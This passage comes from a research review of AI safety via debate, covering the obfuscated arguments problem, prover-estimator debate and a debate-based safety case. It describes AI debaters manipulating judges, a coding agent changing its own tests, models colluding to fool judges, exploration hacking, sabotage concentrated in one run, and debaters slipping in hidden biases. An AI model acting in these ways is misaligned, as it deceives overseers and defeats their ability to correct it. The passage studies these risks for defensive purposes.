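People were also vulnerable to rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of them, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, and only 30% of participants could identify that side. Speaking order had a larger effect, with participants judging correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

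The researchers told the models to use these tactics, so the result does not show that debaters would learn them. They also kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge, which may have made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary debates.

One possible defence is to use several judges. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, and that juries help if the jurors make different mistakes. If 11 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time. But if debaters steer them to a question on which each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. In the human study with Opus 4.5, voting after a debate was 62.5% accurate.

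A jury offers no such help against an obfuscated argument, which can win even if every juror judges the final leaf correctly.

### Why these experiments could have missed the problem

In a mid-2025 discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on prover-estimator debate, Irving wrote that later experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He thought that too little empirical work had examined it in detail as a result. Barnes agreed. She preferred experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and she wanted researchers to test whether a protocol finds the right answer with very high reliability. Researchers who only want to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

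Researchers need fewer debates to detect the effect of obfuscated arguments when judges are more reliable. Suppose that these arguments make the honest side lose an extra 5% of all debates. If judges are otherwise right 58% of the time, researchers need about 1,500 debates with such arguments and 1,500 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If judges are otherwise right 99% of the time, about 200 of each are enough.

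Irving's comment predates the 2026 studies, but none of them meets the requirements either. All five studies with model judges and no human participants used questions with known answers, so the table omits that requirement.

| Study | Trained the debaters to win | Split arguments into subclaims | Measured whether the critic could locate the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | No | No, only whether it knew the verdict |
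| Wells and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Guan and Hou | Tried, with little effect | Yes, in shallow trees | No |
| Arcadia Alignment | No, selected their best arguments | No | No |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | No | No, only whether it knew the verdict |

The two studies that succeeded in training debaters used short arguments that the judge could read in full, and the study that used recursion hardly trained its prover. None of the trained debaters was close in capability to the strongest models of 2026. The reported debates contained no obfuscated arguments, but this is very weak evidence that better debaters would not use them in longer debates.

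No published experiment from UK AISI's funding programme appears to fill the gap. Jacob Pfau has proposed a dataset for a related question. The debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses a particular other theorem. They can see the proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Debates on this dataset would show how often honest debaters can find stable arguments when their case rests on experience and taste.

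A proper test would also have to train the honest debater well. If researchers trained only the dishonest one, they could conclude that a flaw in its argument was impossible to find when the honest debater had simply argued poorly. Barnes now thinks it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments used the wrong tactics, and that they could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. She also thinks her recipe for constructing obfuscated arguments may not work for every claim.

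## Does the problem rule out oversight by adversarial AI systems?

Obfuscated arguments limit what adversarial oversight can settle, but no researcher in this dispute appears to argue that they make it useless. Developers already use related methods. Li and colleagues point to large-scale training in mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The researchers disagree about how many true answers such methods will have to reject, and whether people can do without those answers.

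### How much should debate reveal?

Barnes and Christiano set a very high standard for debate. They wanted it to reveal anything a model knows, using a manageable number of human judgments. They worried most about a model that understands that its plan will have terrible consequences and recommends it anyway. If supervisors knew everything the model knew, they would foresee the consequences too, and could train the model not to make such plans.

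Barnes and Christiano came to believe that debate would not meet this standard for many important decisions, because the arguments behind them are too large and too fragile to check. Suppose a model trained on the records of thousands of bridges correctly predicts that a proposed bridge will fail. Justifying this prediction to a person might take a million steps, and a single mistake could invalidate the argument. Even if every step is right, the supervisors can't safely rely on it.

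Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, replied that Barnes and Christiano expected too much. Learning everything a person knows is hard even when the person is trying to help, because much of that knowledge is intuition. Ngo thought a method would be valuable if it reliably revealed part of what a model knows. To prevent disasters, it would only have to be accurate enough to detect them.

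He also doubted that the physics debates showed much about other subjects. The puzzles were designed to be counterintuitive and sometimes confused people with doctorates in physics. A few weeks of practice might have taught experts to refute the misleading arguments. The debaters also couldn't settle anything by experiment, and science advanced much faster once people began testing predictions.

Experiments would help with the iceberg question, since anyone can test it by melting ice in a full bathtub. They would help less with a transit system whose faults take years to appear. Ngo answered that harmful actions have consequences people can check. But supervisors need to know about some of those consequences before the action is taken.

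Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was less sure either way. He thought obfuscated arguments might be a problem in practice, but that techniques for making models robust ought to help. He said he was very confused about how the two were related.

### False claims can lose anyway

Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that a developer can tolerate some true claims losing as long as false ones don't win. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can defeat a false claim without finding its flaw, so Alice gains nothing from obfuscation. If she is honest, she needs only one stable argument for her answer, and training would reward her for finding it.

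For software, this could mean writing better tests. A reviewer can often tell from a program's structure where bugs are likely, even without finding one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have Alice supply enough tests to make it likely that the program works, even if Bob doubts each individual test.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also argue that people should distrust the arguments their protocol rejects. Human judgments are imprecise, so a conclusion that depends on the exact way many of them combine is doubtful even if everyone is honest. Some of these conclusions are true, but the protocol can't distinguish them from false ones with equally unstable arguments.

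Sam Bowman, who studied debate at New York University and Anthropic, argued for a similar priority in his late 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He wanted judges to stay at 50–50 unless one side had fully made its case, even if that side had clearly debated better. He was willing to let many debates end without a verdict, as long as the verdicts judges did reach were right.

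Experiments by Bowman's group with human debaters did not quite achieve this. Judges were right about 84% of the time, but they confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. The questions were about stories that the debaters had read and could quote, so caution did not eliminate errors even when the evidence was fairly short. Bowman also accepted that his approach fails if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

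The loss is limited to usefulness only if it is safe to go without an answer, and it isn't safe if the rejected argument is a correct warning about a dangerous bridge.

### Barnes's reply

In June 2025, Barnes praised the technical work in the first version of the prover-estimator paper, but wrote that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split tasks recursively. She had always considered the problem one of completeness. The 2020 post was about how to distinguish certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. It did not claim that soundness was impossible, since a judge could achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In her view, the new protocol did not solve the examples in that post.

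The two sides agreed on more than this suggests. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledged that Barnes's post had discussed why completeness requires stability, and that they had not shown that most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, then at the UK AI Security Institute, suggested that most people who knew about the problem had not realised it affected only completeness, so a protocol that defeats false claims would be important news to them.

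Barnes was commenting on the version with the faulty theorem. Her objection is stronger now because the July 2026 correction removed the guarantee that enough independent evidence yields a stable argument, and because Li and colleagues' lower bound limits other protocols too. Barnes also called the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the title, but in the corrected version they write that the protocol mitigates the problem.

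Barnes saw two grounds for hope. The first is that obfuscated arguments may rarely matter in practice. Debaters may be unable to construct them for most claims, or most questions that debaters can answer correctly may have an honest argument short and stable enough to win. She thought exceptions to the latter were easy to find but might be uncommon. Christiano's example is a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. It might translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument for its answer.

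She also hopes for a protocol that accepts even a fragile argument if the debaters would have found any flaw in it. Such a protocol could reject the list of intervals but still accept the proof that the primality test works, because the honest debater's mathematical concepts make the proof's lemmas easy to check.

A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had suggested something similar in 2024. If obfuscated arguments are possible only in particular circumstances, researchers might learn to identify those circumstances. Even then, debate would miss anything a model knows but can't support with an argument that people understand.

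### Sceptics who doubt the judge

The most sceptical early responses raised problems other than obfuscation. In a comment on Ngo's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human judgment evolved to withstand persuasion by other humans. He argued that a system that searches much harder than humans do for statements people rate highly will find some that get high ratings for bad reasons.

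His simplified model treats a rating as true quality plus error, each averaging zero. If quality and error have equal variance, answers rated 3 have an average true quality of 1.5. If the error has ten times the variance, answers rated 11 have an average true quality of 1. The harder a system searches, the more likely it is to find answers with large errors.

Another reader, Charlie Steiner, questioned the comparison between debate and Go because an argument can exploit the person scoring it, whereas no move in Go can change how the game is scored. Steiner concluded that if developers first had to correct people's weaknesses as judges, alignment would come mainly from that correction rather than from debate.

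Ngo largely agreed with Yudkowsky. He hoped that debate would let people evaluate more complex arguments than they otherwise could, and that it would break down only after it had helped researchers find something better. He had no strong intuition about whether this would happen.

A reader, William_S, proposed having people judge each step separately, without seeing the earlier ones, as they could with a mathematical proof. This would leave less room for manipulation. But almost every step of an obfuscated argument passes when checked alone, so judging steps separately would also leave the judge more exposed to obfuscation. A judge who saw more of the argument might notice that its overall structure is suspicious, but a persuasive debater would have more opportunity to manipulate them.

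### Is a better first answer enough?

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind share some of Yudkowsky's pessimism. They expect strong optimisation against any fixed judge, however intelligent, to exploit the judge's flaws unless something counteracts it. They take their training results to suggest that a debate opponent can counteract it.

One proposal would keep only Alice's first answer after training, so it would have Bob argue against every solution like a "highly motivated defense attorney", whether or not the solution is correct. On this view, the honest side doesn't have to win every debate. An obfuscated argument does harm if it leads training to reward worse first answers.

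The argument for adversarial oversight is that the likely alternative, an AI judge without a critic, is worse. An AI agent can produce millions of tokens on one task, which people can't read quickly enough to supply rewards, so Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use models as judges anyway. If a judge misses a coding agent's changes to its own tests, training reinforces the cheating, and the agent may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. A critic that catches more of this cheating is useful even if it also makes false accusations. People would design the rules, audit the results and revise the rules when something went wrong.

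When a task has no known answer, it is harder to tell whether first answers are improving. Kenton and colleagues suggest evaluating these answers with a stronger model that takes no part in training. But if that model couldn't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument either, it might count a false answer as an improvement.

The approach also requires both debaters to try to win, but models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore want to train models through debate before the models become misaligned. After that training, a developer could occasionally run a full debate to look for bad behaviour.

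Developers may also abandon a protocol that rejects too much and use a less safe one instead. Suppose the protocol settles 30 of 100 research questions, all correctly, while an ordinary model judge settles all 100 and gets ten wrong. The developer can see that 70 answers are missing but can't see which ten are wrong, so the less reliable method may look better.

Debate researchers do not appear to have argued this point in detail. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) comes close when it notes that prover-estimator debate would not be very useful if many relevant questions were unstable. In his exchange with Barnes, Pfau also wrote that models will probably carry over what they learn from checkable tasks to looser ones well enough to be usable. Debate's practical value would then depend on how much effort it takes to make the models more reliable.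 Ngo was more optimistic about the effort required, since judging a narrow point takes less human time than judging a whole answer.

### Where the problem sits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, doing work that would take people one to two weeks. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

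The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm.

Obfuscated arguments could undermine the second claim. To support that claim, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process that expands every branch of the argument and has simulated human judges assess each one. Running it would take far too much computation. A developer would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that those answers are mostly true. The full process would expose the false leaf in an obfuscated argument, but a debate that follows one path could miss it.

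Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch before prover-estimator debate was published, and they expected that protocol to close this gap. To rely on it, they had to assume that small errors would not change the outcome of the full process, and they left the space for evidence of that assumption blank. The protocol therefore moves part of the difficulty to another branch of the safety case, where failure means getting no answer instead of a false one.

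Systematic human error is a separate gap, and it can make even the full process wrong. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Irving pointed out that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which is a particular danger when using such methods for automated safety research.

A debater could also define a term differently in different subclaims. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate does not. Some truths about AI research may also depend on taste, which is hard to defend in a debate.

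No debate rules can fully establish the first claim, because a model might avoid trying certain successful strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For example, the model might withhold a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know. Buhl and colleagues know of no robust way to rule this out. It is also unclear whether ordinary training can find the strategies that exist according to the theory.

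The fourth claim limits where the case applies. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, with a 0.1% error rate per action. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more errors in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that could coordinate across runs might concentrate its errors in one run, so the case requires each run to be isolated. The argument fails if a single bad action could cause a catastrophe.

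As a further safeguard, the developers would use a paper only if it passed every one of several debates. This also makes them more likely to reject a sound paper. One with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent debates would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can influence people in ways unrelated to the question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence hinting that neglected maintenance was the cause. The paper proves that in doubly-efficient debate, a debater can introduce biases that are too small to affect its chance of winning but still reveal a lot about such a side issue over enough rounds. Solving the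 obfuscated arguments problem would not prevent this.

### What the disagreement depends on

Brown-Cohen and Irving's position is attractive if important questions usually have stable arguments, since rejecting fragile ones would then do little harm. But if stable arguments are rare, Barnes and Christiano's original worry remains, even though false claims lose the debate.

Even a simple question can be unstable. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post gave the example of whether the largest person in the world is a man. The answer depends heavily on how often a random man is larger than a random woman. If there are four billion men and four billion women, and the sizes of each group follow bell curves of equal width, increasing that frequency from 50% to 60% raises the chance that the largest person is a man from 50% to about 90%.

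It is also unclear whether training leads debaters to obfuscate. If it doesn't, a strict protocol would reject fragile but honest arguments for little benefit, and simpler forms of debate might be enough. If it does, Kenton and colleagues' approach is the most vulnerable, because improvements on short mathematics problems might not carry over to tasks where the critic can't find the flaw.

Researchers also make different assumptions about what the debaters know. Prover-estimator debate assumes that Bob knows what Alice knows, while Li and colleagues' protocol does not require this. Barnes's second hope depends on the debaters' ability to find flaws, and two copies of one model may share blind spots as well as knowledge.

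Rejection does more harm in some decisions than in others. The research agent in Buhl and colleagues' sketch could spend another 12 hours looking for better evidence. An engineer deciding whether to close a bridge may not have that time, and the best evidence available may be a model's experience with thousands of other bridges.
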